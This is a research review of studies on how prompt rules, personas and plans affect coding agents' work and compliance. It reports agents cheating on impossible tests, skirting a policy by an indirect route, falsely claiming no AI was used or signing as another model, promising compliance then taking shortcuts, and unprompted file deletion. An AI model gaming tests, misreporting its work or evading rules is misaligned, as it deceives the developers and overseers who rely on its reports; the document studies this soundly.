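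Detailed procedures carry a different risk, which is that they may make unsafe actions more likely. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) removed the step-by-step sections from skills and kept the descriptions. The rate of unsafe actions fell by 19.4, 13.9 and 7.7 percentage points on three benchmarks. The shorter text alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because removing the descriptions instead left the rate 6 to 19 points higher than removing the procedures did. A plausible explanation is that clear steps help an agent carry out a request whether or not it should.

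### Personas

Many prompts begin by giving the model a persona, such as an expert engineer. Zhang and colleagues see a parallel between their results and another of their studies, in which a sceptical persona cut a weak model's tendency to agree with users from 50% to 5%. The parallel is loose because "be a sceptic" is a directive, not a prohibition, and because a model that flatters users less does not necessarily finish more work.

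In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) tested how personas affect an agent's ability to find problems planted in engineering tasks. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5 with either no persona, a one-line persona, a profile of a named expert written from the model's memory, or a profile compiled from that expert's published work. It found 94–97% of the problems in every condition. The results rule out a ten-point loss from the compiled profile, but they could not have shown much of a gain because the agent already found at least 95% of the problems without a persona.

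Personas did change the answers in other ways. On short, open questions, judges could usually tell which expert's profile the agent had loaded. When Kassis asked about obscure positions the experts had taken, the agent gave a wrong position in one to four of 20 answers with the one-line and from-memory personas. Without a persona, it never did so and usually declined to answer when it did not know. An instruction to sound like an expert can evidently make an agent less likely to admit ignorance, which is a drawback for a developer who wants truthful reports.

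*Principled Personas* (2025) proposes that an expert persona should at least not lower performance in its own field, a standard some personas fail. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites a study, PRISM, in which expert personas improved results on tasks that depend on alignment training but worsened knowledge recall. A coding agent needs accurate knowledge of languages and libraries, so telling it that it is a world-class engineer could harm its work as well as waste space.

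## Whether instructions to plan and verify help

Two lines of the invented behavioural code tell an agent to write a plan before its first change and to claim success only with evidence. Such rules help only if they change what the agent does and the change improves the result. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues measured both effects in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026). They gave coding agents real bug reports but had already applied the correct fix, so the right response was to leave the code alone.

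### When there is nothing to fix

The same five researchers had run the large test of AGENTS.md files. For this study they used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An agent passed if it changed no executable code, though it could add tests, comments or documentation. Outdated reports are common, and the researchers cite an estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports.

Given only the bug report, agents running five models made unnecessary changes in 35–65% of the tasks. The researchers then tested three added instructions on two of the models. The table shows how often each agent correctly left the code alone.

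| Prompt | Instruction added to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | Edit the code to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, say so and change nothing, otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The instruction to reproduce the bug changed how Sonnet worked. Before editing, it reproduced the bug or tried to in 42.5% of runs with the report alone, 70.0% with the Reproduce prompt and 81.5% with the Abstain or fix prompt. But the Reproduce prompt made almost no difference to Sonnet's results, and GPT-5.4 mini did 13 points worse with it than with the report alone.

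The choice of prompt affected what Sonnet did once it knew the bug was gone. With the Reproduce prompt, it recognised this in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. With the Abstain or fix prompt, the figures were 81.0% and 80.5%. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the wording changed what the agent treated as success, not its ability to find out whether the bug existed.

Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest of four settings increased correct abstention only from 61.5% to 65.8%. The same model had scored 60.5% at the highest setting in the main experiment, so two results at the same setting differed by more than this increase. The "Abstain or fix" prompt did not measurably change how many bugs either model solved when the bugs were still there.

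However, the Reproduce prompt tested more than reproduction, because it continued "Then fix the issue", which assumes that the bug exists and orders a change. An instruction to reproduce the bug before deciding what to do might have worked better. The Abstain or fix prompt both made inaction acceptable and ordered the agent not to edit if the bug was absent, so the experiment cannot show whether permission to do nothing would have been enough on its own.

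The figures for Sonnet's behaviour are approximate, because a language model labelled the runs. The researchers also labelled 50 of the runs by hand. On those runs, about a fifth of the labelling model's labels were wrong, and it missed a quarter of the behaviours the researchers found.

### The cost on half-fixed bugs

Giving agents the option to abstain did harm when a bug was only partly fixed. The researchers applied a faulty patch from a weaker model to each of 150 tasks, so the agent still needed to change the code. Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks when given only the report, and in 81.3% with the "Abstain or fix" prompt. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%.

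Agents solved few of these tasks with either prompt. Sonnet's success rate was 8.7% with the report only and 6.0% with the option to abstain, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the faulty patch, it solved 27.3% of the same tasks. The patch therefore affected the success rate much more than the choice of prompt did. A plausible explanation is that the patch removed the symptom described in the report but not the underlying fault, so an agent that tried to reproduce the symptom found nothing wrong.

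For Sonnet, the option to abstain prevented about 16 unnecessary edits per 100 outdated reports and caused about 11 more wrongful abstentions per 100 half-fixed bugs. Whether a developer should add it depends on which kind of report is more common and on who reviews the result. An unnecessary edit gives a reviewer something to inspect, but if the agent answers that the bug no longer exists, the issue may be closed.

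### Tests that repeat the agent's mistake

Reproducing a bug helps only if the agent writes a correct test for it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found cases where an incorrect test made the result worse. They used SWE-agent, a harness whose system prompt contains a four-step plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, change the code, and validate the change. They analysed 21,120 runs by four models under eight versions of the prompt.

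Without the plan, each model solved 11 to 34 tasks that it had failed with the plan. Variation between runs accounted for many of these, but 4 to 16 tasks per model remained. On those tasks, the model with the plan wrote an incorrect reproduction test, then repeatedly changed the code and failed the test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct fix. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have memorised some of these fixes during training.

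Wrong code can also pass a wrong test, as when Codex wrote tests that matched its own misreading of Dhuri's rules. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 30 are wrong, 20 of them because it misread the bug report. Those 20 will pass tests based on the same misreading. Even if the other 10 fail and every correct patch passes, 20 of the 90 passing patches are wrong. Selecting the patches that pass the agent's own tests therefore raises the share that are correct only from 70% to 78%.

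Tests from another source can expose such a misreading. In the study of already-fixed bugs, adding a correct test for the bug to the project, without any added instruction, raised the rate of correct abstention from 65.0% to 72.7% for Sonnet and from 60.5% to 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. This is a reason for a behavioural code to ask the agent to run the project's existing tests as well as any it writes.

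DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks when Liu and colleagues added a step to run existing tests at the start and end of the plan. The long test output seems to have led it to repair the test environment instead of finding the bug. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran existing tests without being told to, did about as well as before. OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6.2 to write new tests only if the user or project requires them or they would catch a specific fault that existing tests would miss.

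### What a standard plan adds

All four models solved fewer tasks without the four-step plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved only slightly fewer, probably because they largely followed the same steps anyway. The drop was larger for the two DeepSeek models, which tended to go straight from reading the code to changing it when they didn't have the plan. This fits the view that a model needs a rule mainly when training has not already taught it the behaviour.

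Deleting one step from the plan could do more harm than deleting the whole plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved noticeably fewer tasks when the plan omitted the reproduction step, and GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation. A model given an incomplete plan may treat the missing step as unnecessary, whereas a model with no plan follows its own routine.

DeepSeek-R1's collapse came instead from malformed tool calls. It wrote them in 349 of the 497 tasks when the plan omitted reproduction, and in 413 when the researchers only added a summary of changes at the end. These results show how easily a prompt change could disrupt the model, but they are weak evidence about the value of either step.

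Comparing runs that followed the plan with runs that didn't is also a poor way to judge the plan's value. Devstral-small's successful runs followed the plan more closely than its failed runs. GPT-5 mini's successful runs followed it less closely, though the difference was not significant, because the model skipped steps on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, a 2026 study of live supervision, also reports plan violations in some runs that solved their tasks.

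### Plans that agents declare and do not follow

Line 2 of the invented code asks the agent to write its own plan, whereas SWE-agent's plan came from its developers. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carry out the plans they write, using three open models on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified.

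A program matched each step of the declared plan to the agent's actions. It counted the plan as kept only if every step it could check appeared in the declared order, though other actions could come in between. The agents kept their plans in 42–68% of WebArena runs, depending on the model, but in only 12–45% of runs on the other three benchmarks. The abstract gives the second range as 22–45%, which omits the lowest result, 12.1% for Gemma 4 on SWE-bench.

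Agents kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but 5–21% of those with six or seven. Part of this decline occurs because a plan counts as kept only if every step is kept. An agent that kept each step 85% of the time, independently, would keep 52% of four-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans.

The measure is also rough. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with each other at only 0.35, so even people found it hard to say whether an agent had kept to its plan.

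Oota and colleagues also compared how often the agent succeeded without a plan, with the plan in its prompt, and with software that made it work through the plan's structure. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Plan enforced by software, best structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 91.8% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
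| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 58.0% |

Across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, putting a plan in the prompt changed the success rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and results ranged from a loss of 2.4 to a gain of 4.4. This is the most direct evidence here on a rule such as "write a plan before making the first change", and it suggests that the rule by itself does very little for these models.

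The scores in the last column are inflated because the researchers picked the best of four structures after seeing the results. On three of the benchmarks, the best structure also tried several plans and kept the most promising attempt. When DeepSeek chose the structure itself, it scored 72.1% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on SWE-bench, but only 46.0% on WebArena, slightly below its score with the plan in the prompt. Extra attempts do not explain all of the improvement, because on ALFWorld the structure with several plans beat the best of three independent runs without a plan by 12 to 38 points, depending on the model.

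A sensible-looking plan was also a poor predictor of success. When a language model rated the quality of the ALFWorld plans, the correlation between its ratings and whether the agent completed the task was at most 0.18. Most types of plan averaged at least 2.4 out of 3, so the ratings varied little, which limits the correlation they could show. Still, a developer who approves of an agent's plan has learned little about whether the work will succeed.

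### How often an agent should plan

Planning should matter most when an early choice limits what the agent can do later. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared ways of choosing actions in multi-step question-answering tasks. Methods that scored only the next step often chose a first move that looked promising but didn't lead to the answer, and their accuracy fell quickly as tasks grew longer. Accuracy fell more slowly with a method that looked ahead to later outcomes. This result shows that looking ahead helps, but the method was a search procedure, so it doesn't show that an instruction in a prompt can make an agent look ahead.

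Planning too often can also hurt performance. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had Llama 3.3 70B play Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, and explore a partly visible graph. They told it to plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals or never, with 100 runs of each game. Performance in both games peaked at an intermediate interval. In the graph task, the agent that planned at every step doubled back the most.

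Paglieri and colleagues explain the result by comparing the benefit of a new plan with its cost. The benefit is how much better the agent can expect to do with the new plan than with the old one. The cost includes tokens, time and instability. They describe instability as

k × f × (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. Frequent planning is therefore most harmful when the plans are poor, because the agent keeps switching between bad ideas.

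Planning too rarely leaves the agent with a stale plan, since its actions and discoveries change the situation. Simple arithmetic shows why the best interval lies in between. Suppose each new plan costs the agent c units of progress, and each step that a plan ages costs s more. An agent that plans every n steps loses an average of

c/n + s(n − 1)/2

units per step. With c = 8 and s = 1, it loses 8 units per step if it plans every time, 3.5 if it plans every fourth step, and 8 again if it plans every sixteenth. In a task with few surprises, s is small and one plan can last a long time.

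*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a study of agents that used tools to work with data on tasks with clear requirements. Agents that wrote one full plan and revised it only when needed were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every action, and used a third to a half as many tokens.

Paglieri and colleagues told models to "plan only when necessary", but the models often planned at every step or not at all. Training worked better. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained first on examples of occasional planning and then by trial and error, slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model in Crafter while generating 85% fewer tokens. These models are old, and current ones may follow the instruction better.

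### Plans that end the run

Vendors' advice on planning has changed with their models. OpenAI credited an explicit planning prompt with a 4% gain for GPT-4.1, which did not reason before answering. GPT-5.3-Codex does reason first, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* advises developers to remove all prompts for an upfront plan or status updates, because such prompts can make the model stop before the work is complete.

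This probably happens when the agent announces its plan in a message without a tool call, which ends the run. A later passage in the guide limits the warning to models before GPT-5.3-Codex and says developers can prompt the newer model for intermediate messages, so the advice is not entirely consistent.

OpenAI did not abandon planning either. The guide's sample prompt provides a planning tool, which records the plan through a tool call and so keeps the loop going. The prompt tells the model to skip the tool on roughly the easiest 25% of tasks, never to finish with only a plan, and to mark every planned item as done, blocked or cancelled before it stops. In Codex, OpenAI also recommends a separate planning mode, in which the agent gathers information and asks the user questions before it writes code. The suggested prompt for GPT-6.2 doesn't tell the model to plan first, but does tell it to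 carry out a plan rather than end its turn with one.

Agents also stop early without announcing a plan. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) examined failures by several kinds of agent running Qwen3-32B and classed 78% as premature stopping. When a question required a long chain of facts, some agents tried to answer it in one or two steps, then gave up when that failed. Telling such an agent to continue may not be enough if it cannot break the question into smaller parts.

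### Stated principles and worked examples

The same paper tested whether written principles can teach a model to do that. Its agent, DOLORES, splits a task into small pieces and passes each one to code, a language model or another copy of itself. The prompt normally contains 5 to 10 worked examples of such splits for each benchmark. In one version the researchers removed the examples, and in another they replaced them with written principles, such as using code for whatever code can do. The table shows Qwen3-32B's scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

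| Benchmark | Worked examples | Neither | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 0.241 | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| PhantomWiki | 0.369 | 0.113 | 0.080 |
| SynthWorlds | 0.346 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| Oolong | 0.132 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

The model scored lower with the principles than without them on all four benchmarks, but two of the differences are tiny. If the principles had no effect, lower scores on all four would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The benefit of the examples is much clearer, but it may exaggerate how much examples help in general, because the researchers based them on invented tasks that resembled each benchmark, and the examples also showed the model how to write DOLORES's unusual commands. Anthropic found that examples narrow the approaches its newest models try, which is another reason not to generalise from Qwen3-32B.

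Principles may help more if a model first works out what they mean for the task. *Principles That Guide, Actions That Inform* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ScienceWorld, a text simulation where agents carry out simple experiments. The system stored earlier runs, summarised them, and derived procedures and then general principles from the summaries. Before each new task, it could give the agent the relevant principles as written or first have a model turn them into instructions for that task.

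| Material added to the prompt | Qwen3.8-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 25.0 |
| Records of earlier runs | 63.7 | 54.8 |
| Summaries and procedures | 64.5 | 55.0 |
| The same, with principles as written | 63.9 | 54.5 |
| The same, with principles adapted to the task | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| Adapted principles, with checks on each action | 67.0 | 56.2 |

Adding the principles as written lowered both scores by about half a point. Adapting them raised the scores by 1.7 and 0.8 points over summaries and procedures alone. Ye and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences this small could be noise, but the conditions rank in the same order for both models. Most of the improvement came from the records of earlier runs, which contain specific actions and their results.

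Some of the gain may have come from the extra chance to think about the task that the model got while adapting the principles, because the study had no arm in which the model wrote task instructions without any principles. A developer could try something similar with a behavioural code by asking the agent to restate, before it starts, what each rule requires in the current task. For line 3 of the invented code, the agent would name the tests that would count as evidence before it has any result to defend.

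## Which rules agents follow and which they ignore

An agent may restate a rule, or even promise to follow it, and still break it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4 to open a set of files one at a time, without scripts or helper agents. In all ten runs, the model agreed and then took a shortcut.

Hidden tests would usually miss such a breach, so researchers measure compliance separately. Compliance varies so much between rules that the average for a whole behavioural code is a poor indicator of how often agents follow any one rule.

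### Instructions in public repositories

The broadest evidence comes from real projects. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined 6,541 commits, or saved changes, that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 public repositories. They matched each commit to the version of the rules file that existed at the time, and then turned the instructions into measurements:

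1. A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of the files. It kept the 6,552 that were explicit, described a concrete action and would leave evidence in the changed files.
2. For each instruction, a second model wrote ten scripts to check compliance. It also wrote ten pairs of invented commits, each pair containing one commit that followed the instruction and one that broke it.
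3. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions.
4. They ran each script on the real commits that touched a relevant type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had such a commit.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but few instructions were close to that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and the remaining 8.3% some of the time.

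Small samples explain some of this split. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had just one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% still had a rate of 0% or 100%. If agents had followed every instruction 60% of the time, independently in each commit, fewer than 9% of those instructions would have had such a rate.

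Faulty scripts probably explain some of the rest. One of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts and found that 27 did not implement their instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the rules file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A script with that mistake would fail nearly every commit, whatever the agent did, pushing the instruction's compliance rate towards 0%. Other scripts pushed the rate towards 100%, because 62.3% of those accepted reported compliance when given a commit with nothing relevant in it. The researchers excluded commits that touched the wrong type of file, but a file of the right type can also contain nothing relevant.

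The method also leaves out most rules of conduct. "Run the linter before committing" is a clear instruction, but the finished files don't show whether the agent did it. Instructions about building and running the software made up 8.8% of the explicit, concrete instructions but only 2.9% of those that also left evidence. A commit would rarely show whether an agent had followed any of the four lines of the invented code.

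Instructions about the development process, such as how to name branches or format commit messages, had the lowest average compliance of any sizeable category, at 34.0%. The average was 49.2% for instructions about testing and 63.6% for those about implementation details. Only the difference between testing and implementation details remained significant when Voria and colleagues required more commits per instruction. Copilot followed its instructions more often than Claude Code did (66.0% against 52.2%), but the two agents had different rules files and worked on different projects.

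A high compliance rate does not show that a rule caused the behaviour, because the study had no commits made without the rule. An agent told to write method names in camelCase could comply just by copying the style of the surrounding code, and the developer may have written the rule because the project already used camelCase. Failures are more informative, because if an agent never follows a rule and the script is sound, the rule did not produce the required behaviour.

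### Not reading a rule and not obeying it

Many open-source projects now have rules about contributions made with AI. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested four kinds: refuse to contribute where the project bans AI work, disclose AI assistance, run the required checks, and hand certain steps to a human. They gave agents 106 real issues from 49 repositories and asked for a fix with a description for the project's reviewers. Each of four agents made 280 runs under three conditions:

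- **Unaided:** the repository as a contributor's agent would find it.
- **Reminder:** one added sentence in AGENTS.md saying that contributions must comply with the project's AI policy.
- **Quotation:** the relevant rule copied word for word into AGENTS.md.

If an agent broke the rule in an unaided run, it was told in one message which clause it had broken and asked to correct the violation. The feedback rows below also count runs that complied without this message. Most percentages are based on 25 to 30 runs.

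| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| | Quotation | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose | Unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Quotation | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | Feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
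| Verify | Unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| | Quotation | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | Feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The agents mostly broke rules they had not read. They opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 unaided runs, and never opened it in 242 of the 248 runs with a violation. Most of the recorded openings came after the feedback message, so apparently few agents looked for the policy because of the reminder.

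The quotation condition put the rule in a file that the agent loads automatically, which separates not knowing the rule from disobeying it. Disclosure rose by 36 to 43 percentage points for three of the four agents, so much of their earlier failure to disclose probably came from not knowing the rule. Refusal hardly changed. With the ban loaded, three agents never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused in three of 30 runs.

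Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that reminders and quotations made agents verify their work more often, but in their results only feedback did. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of unaided runs, mostly without having seen the rule, so it was complying out of habit. GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in 4% of unaided runs, 8% of runs with the rule quoted, and every run after feedback, so it was evidently able to do what the rule required. The feedback may have worked better because it came at the end of the run and named one omission, while the quotation was part of a file the agent loaded at the start.

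Agents handed a step to a human as rarely as they refused. None did so in the 37 unaided runs, and after feedback only DeepSeek did, in three of nine runs.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it. That fits how agents responded to feedback that they should withdraw a finished contribution. It does not explain why the quoted ban also failed, since agents received the ban before they had done any work.

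A conflict between the user and the project may be a better explanation, since the user had asked for a fix and the ban came from a project file. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 32 tasks that each contained one pair of contradictory instructions. When the user's request contradicted the project's documentation, the models followed the user in 67–96% of cases. When the system prompt contradicted the documentation, they followed the system prompt in 61–94%. When the user contradicted the system prompt, they followed the user in 40–64%. A ban might therefore work better in the system prompt than in AGENTS.md, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

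The scoring was also strict, and the agents submitted nothing to the real projects. A run counted as a refusal only if the agent said it was declining because of the policy. An agent that wrote the fix but warned the user not to submit it would presumably have failed, although many users would be satisfied with that answer.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that stronger models are less likely to withdraw banned contributions after feedback, because GPT-5.5 withdrew none of its 30 and GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew two. That difference could easily be chance, and GPT-5.5 was the only agent that ever refused when it had the ban from the start.

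Some agents made false statements about AI assistance. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, which is why feedback raised GPT-5.3-Codex's disclosure rate only to 55%. In other runs, an agent ticked a box stating that no AI had been used. The harness has the name of the model it is running, so it could fill in the name automatically.

### Many rules at once

A behavioural code usually contains many rules, and a developer may need the agent to follow all of them. Small failure rates add up across rules, so an agent that follows each of 20 rules 98% of the time may follow all 20 in only 67% of runs. Instruction-following benchmarks therefore usually report both how often a model follows individual rules and how often it follows every rule in a task.

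*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark of this kind for agents, combined the system prompts of 50 real applications, including Cursor, with invented user requests. Its 707 test cases have an average of 11.9 rules each. The models tested, all now old, wrote a single response to each case rather than working through a task.

Ding and colleagues ran agents on 217 coding tasks in Claude Code and two other harnesses, recorded the full trajectories, and had three language models judge them against a checklist. The checks covered the system prompt, rules files, skills, tool descriptions and the user's requests. Each task had 32.7 checks on average, some of which applied only in certain situations.

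*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these benchmarks, tested 14 models on conversations in which the user or the system prompt adds requirements along the way, and scored only the final answer. One set of tasks has exact format requirements, such as placing a keyword at a given position, while the other has requirements on content and manner, such as keeping to a persona. The newest models tested, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest available.

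| Benchmark | Rules per task | Single rules followed | Tasks with every rule followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 11.9 | 44–60% | 10–27% |
| Ding and colleagues | 32.7 | 80–86% | 10–28% |
| Xu and colleagues, format | 1–3 | 37.5% on average | 25.1% on average, 48.4% at best |
| Xu and colleagues, content and manner | 6.8 | 90.6% on average | 53–77% |

Failures tend to cluster in the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.6% of individual checks in Ding and colleagues' test. If all 33 checks on a typical task applied and failures were independent, it would have passed every check in fewer than 1% of tasks. It actually did so in 28.1%, so some tasks must have been fairly easy to complete without a violation, while others produced several.

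Xu and colleagues found that models were less likely to meet all the format requirements in a task as the number of requirements grew. On average, the models met the requirement in 33.4% of tasks with one, both in 20.5% of tasks with two, and all three in 12.5% of tasks with three. Each added requirement cut the rate by about 39%. But the share of single requirements that the models met stayed between 33% and 40%, so extra requirements gave the models more chances to fail without making each one harder to follow. For requirements on content and manner, the share also stayed within a narrow range, between 84% and 93%, even in tasks with 15 to 20 of them.

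This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues saw no fall in task completion when they gave an agent 50 rules. An agent can pass a hidden test without following every rule, so neglecting one more style instruction doesn't change the result. A developer who needs every rule followed has a stronger reason to keep the behavioural code short.

Qwen3.5 27B also met every format requirement more often when it reasoned before answering, in 37.6% of tasks compared with 22.3% without reasoning, though its responses were several times longer. For tasks that agents had partly failed, Ding and colleagues told them in the user's request which checks they had failed, and the share of tasks with no violation rose by 7 to 17 percentage points.

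Models followed some types of rule more often than others, even within the same prompt. Qi and colleagues found that models followed plainly stated rules 46–60% of the time, rules about how to use tools 40–46% of the time, and rules that applied only under some condition 24–42% of the time. Tsuchida and colleagues also found that agents often miss rules written as conditionals.

### Prohibitions and procedures

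Agents usually obey prohibitions when they can still complete the task without breaking them. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents that work with customer records. Its 165 tasks with a prohibition were each attempted in sixteen model runs, for a total of 2,640 trials. Agents broke no prohibition in 91.2% of trials but met all the task's requirements in only 66.8%. In 644 trials (24%), the agent broke no prohibition but failed for another reason. Some of these agents may have complied only because they failed before they reached the point where they could take the forbidden action.

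Agents sometimes ignore rules that require a particular procedure. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which converts regulations into rules for agents, GPT-5 completed 98.2% of tasks but had a compliance rate of 35.2%. *MANTRA* (2026) checked the order of agents' tool calls on 285 tasks and found that none of six models followed procedures very reliably. Weaker models often called a tool that changes data before calling any tool that reads it. An agent can skip a required step and still reach the right result, so the task itself doesn't make it go back.

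Shin's experiments suggest that agents skip a procedure most readily when the harness offers a quicker way. All six models Shin tested were told to read files one by one, and they failed to do so in all 60 runs. They followed an instruction to mask private data 4% of the time and one to keep an audit trail 97% of the time. Removing the tools that let the model delegate the reading raised compliance with the file-reading instruction from 0% to 74.7%.

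Shin attributes the pattern to training that rewards what a model writes but not how it did the work. An audit trail is written output, which fits this account. A simpler explanation for the file-reading rule is that opening fifty files takes fifty steps and a batch command takes one. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. Still, the effect of removing the tools is a good reason to check what the harness makes easy before rewriting a rule.

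### Rules that oppose the goal

Agents are most likely to break a rule when obeying it means failing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this with coding tasks whose tests an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54.0% of one set of these tasks, though the researchers had written their prompts to minimise cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models in the study cheated less than an older one.

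Anthropic has run similar tests with and without an instruction not to cheat. The results below show the share of impossible tasks on which each model cheated. They come from *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview.

| Tasks | Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
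| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Operating a computer | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Operating a computer | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction cut Mythos Preview's cheating by about half on the coding tasks and by about 70% on the computer tasks, but the model still cheated on a fifth of the coding tasks. The instruction helped much less with Opus 4.6, which cheated more often on the computer tasks when given it, though that rise may be due to chance.

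A rule against cheating may prevent some attempts but leave the more effective ones. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms* compared several prompts on older models. Models told not to cheat had the most runs with no attempt to do so, but their remaining attempts succeeded more often than attempts under some other prompts, because the models acted more decisively. If the remaining attempts are also harder for an outside check to stop, a rule that halves the number of attempts would prevent less than half of the harm.

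Some agents obey the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's account of a customer-service test in which the model found an indirect way to make a change that the policy did not allow directly. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic stated that the policy was meant to prevent the change by any route. This helped because the original wording had left a gap. Stating the purpose might not stop an agent that already understands the rule and breaks it to finish the task.

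Rules against giving users certain kinds of help create a similar conflict in conversation. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) gave three small or mid-sized models roles such as tutor and job interviewer, then had a simulated user pressure them to break each rule. As a tutor, Qwen3-32B clearly broke the academic integrity rule in 83.6% of conversations, for instance by supplying a complete solution. This rate is much higher than in ordinary use because the researchers searched for situations that caused failures.

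The same study suggests that agents are also less likely to follow a rule that conflicts with a habit from training. The models played a menacing game character that had to stay in role but respond if the player signalled distress. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B ignored the player's signals in about 60% of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often made the opposite mistake, breaking character in 73%. Ghate and colleagues think Haiku's safety training made it reluctant to play the part. If so, the same code could need to emphasise different rules for different models.

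### What predicts compliance

Across these studies, what a rule asks of the agent is a better guide to compliance than its subject.

| What the rule asks | Example | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent already does | Run the required checks (GPT-5.5) | 92% with or without the rule quoted |
| Avoid an action the task does not need | Prohibitions in work with customer records | 91% |
| Add a small step | Disclose AI assistance | 17–40% unaided, 20–77% with the rule quoted |
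| Notice a condition, then act | Conditional rules in system prompts | 24–42%, against 46–60% for plain rules |
| Take a long route when a short one exists | Open every file individually | 0%, or 75% without the tools for the shortcut |
| Give up the result the user asked for | Refuse to contribute | 0% unaided, 0–10% with the rule quoted |

The rows come from different models and tests, so their order is only approximate. Some rules belong in more than one row. For example, a ban on AI contributions contradicts the user's request and is usually in a file the agent never opens. No study here varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

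Under the classification, the four lines of the invented code should fare differently. Line 1, which tells the agent to keep working until the task is done, agrees with the goal, so the agent should follow it readily. Lines 2 and 3 add steps, so they should work best where the agent is sure to see them and a check can send it back if it skips one. Line 4 is the least predictable, because an agent will probably ask before deleting a file that has little to do with its task but is more likely to go ahead without asking when deletion looks like the quickest way to finish, as an agent did at PocketOS.

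## Whether agents keep to the rules over long runs

An agent may follow a rule early in a run and break it later, which researchers call drift. An average compliance rate can't show drift, because an agent that breaks the rule one time in ten throughout the run can have the same average as one that follows it perfectly until the last tenth.

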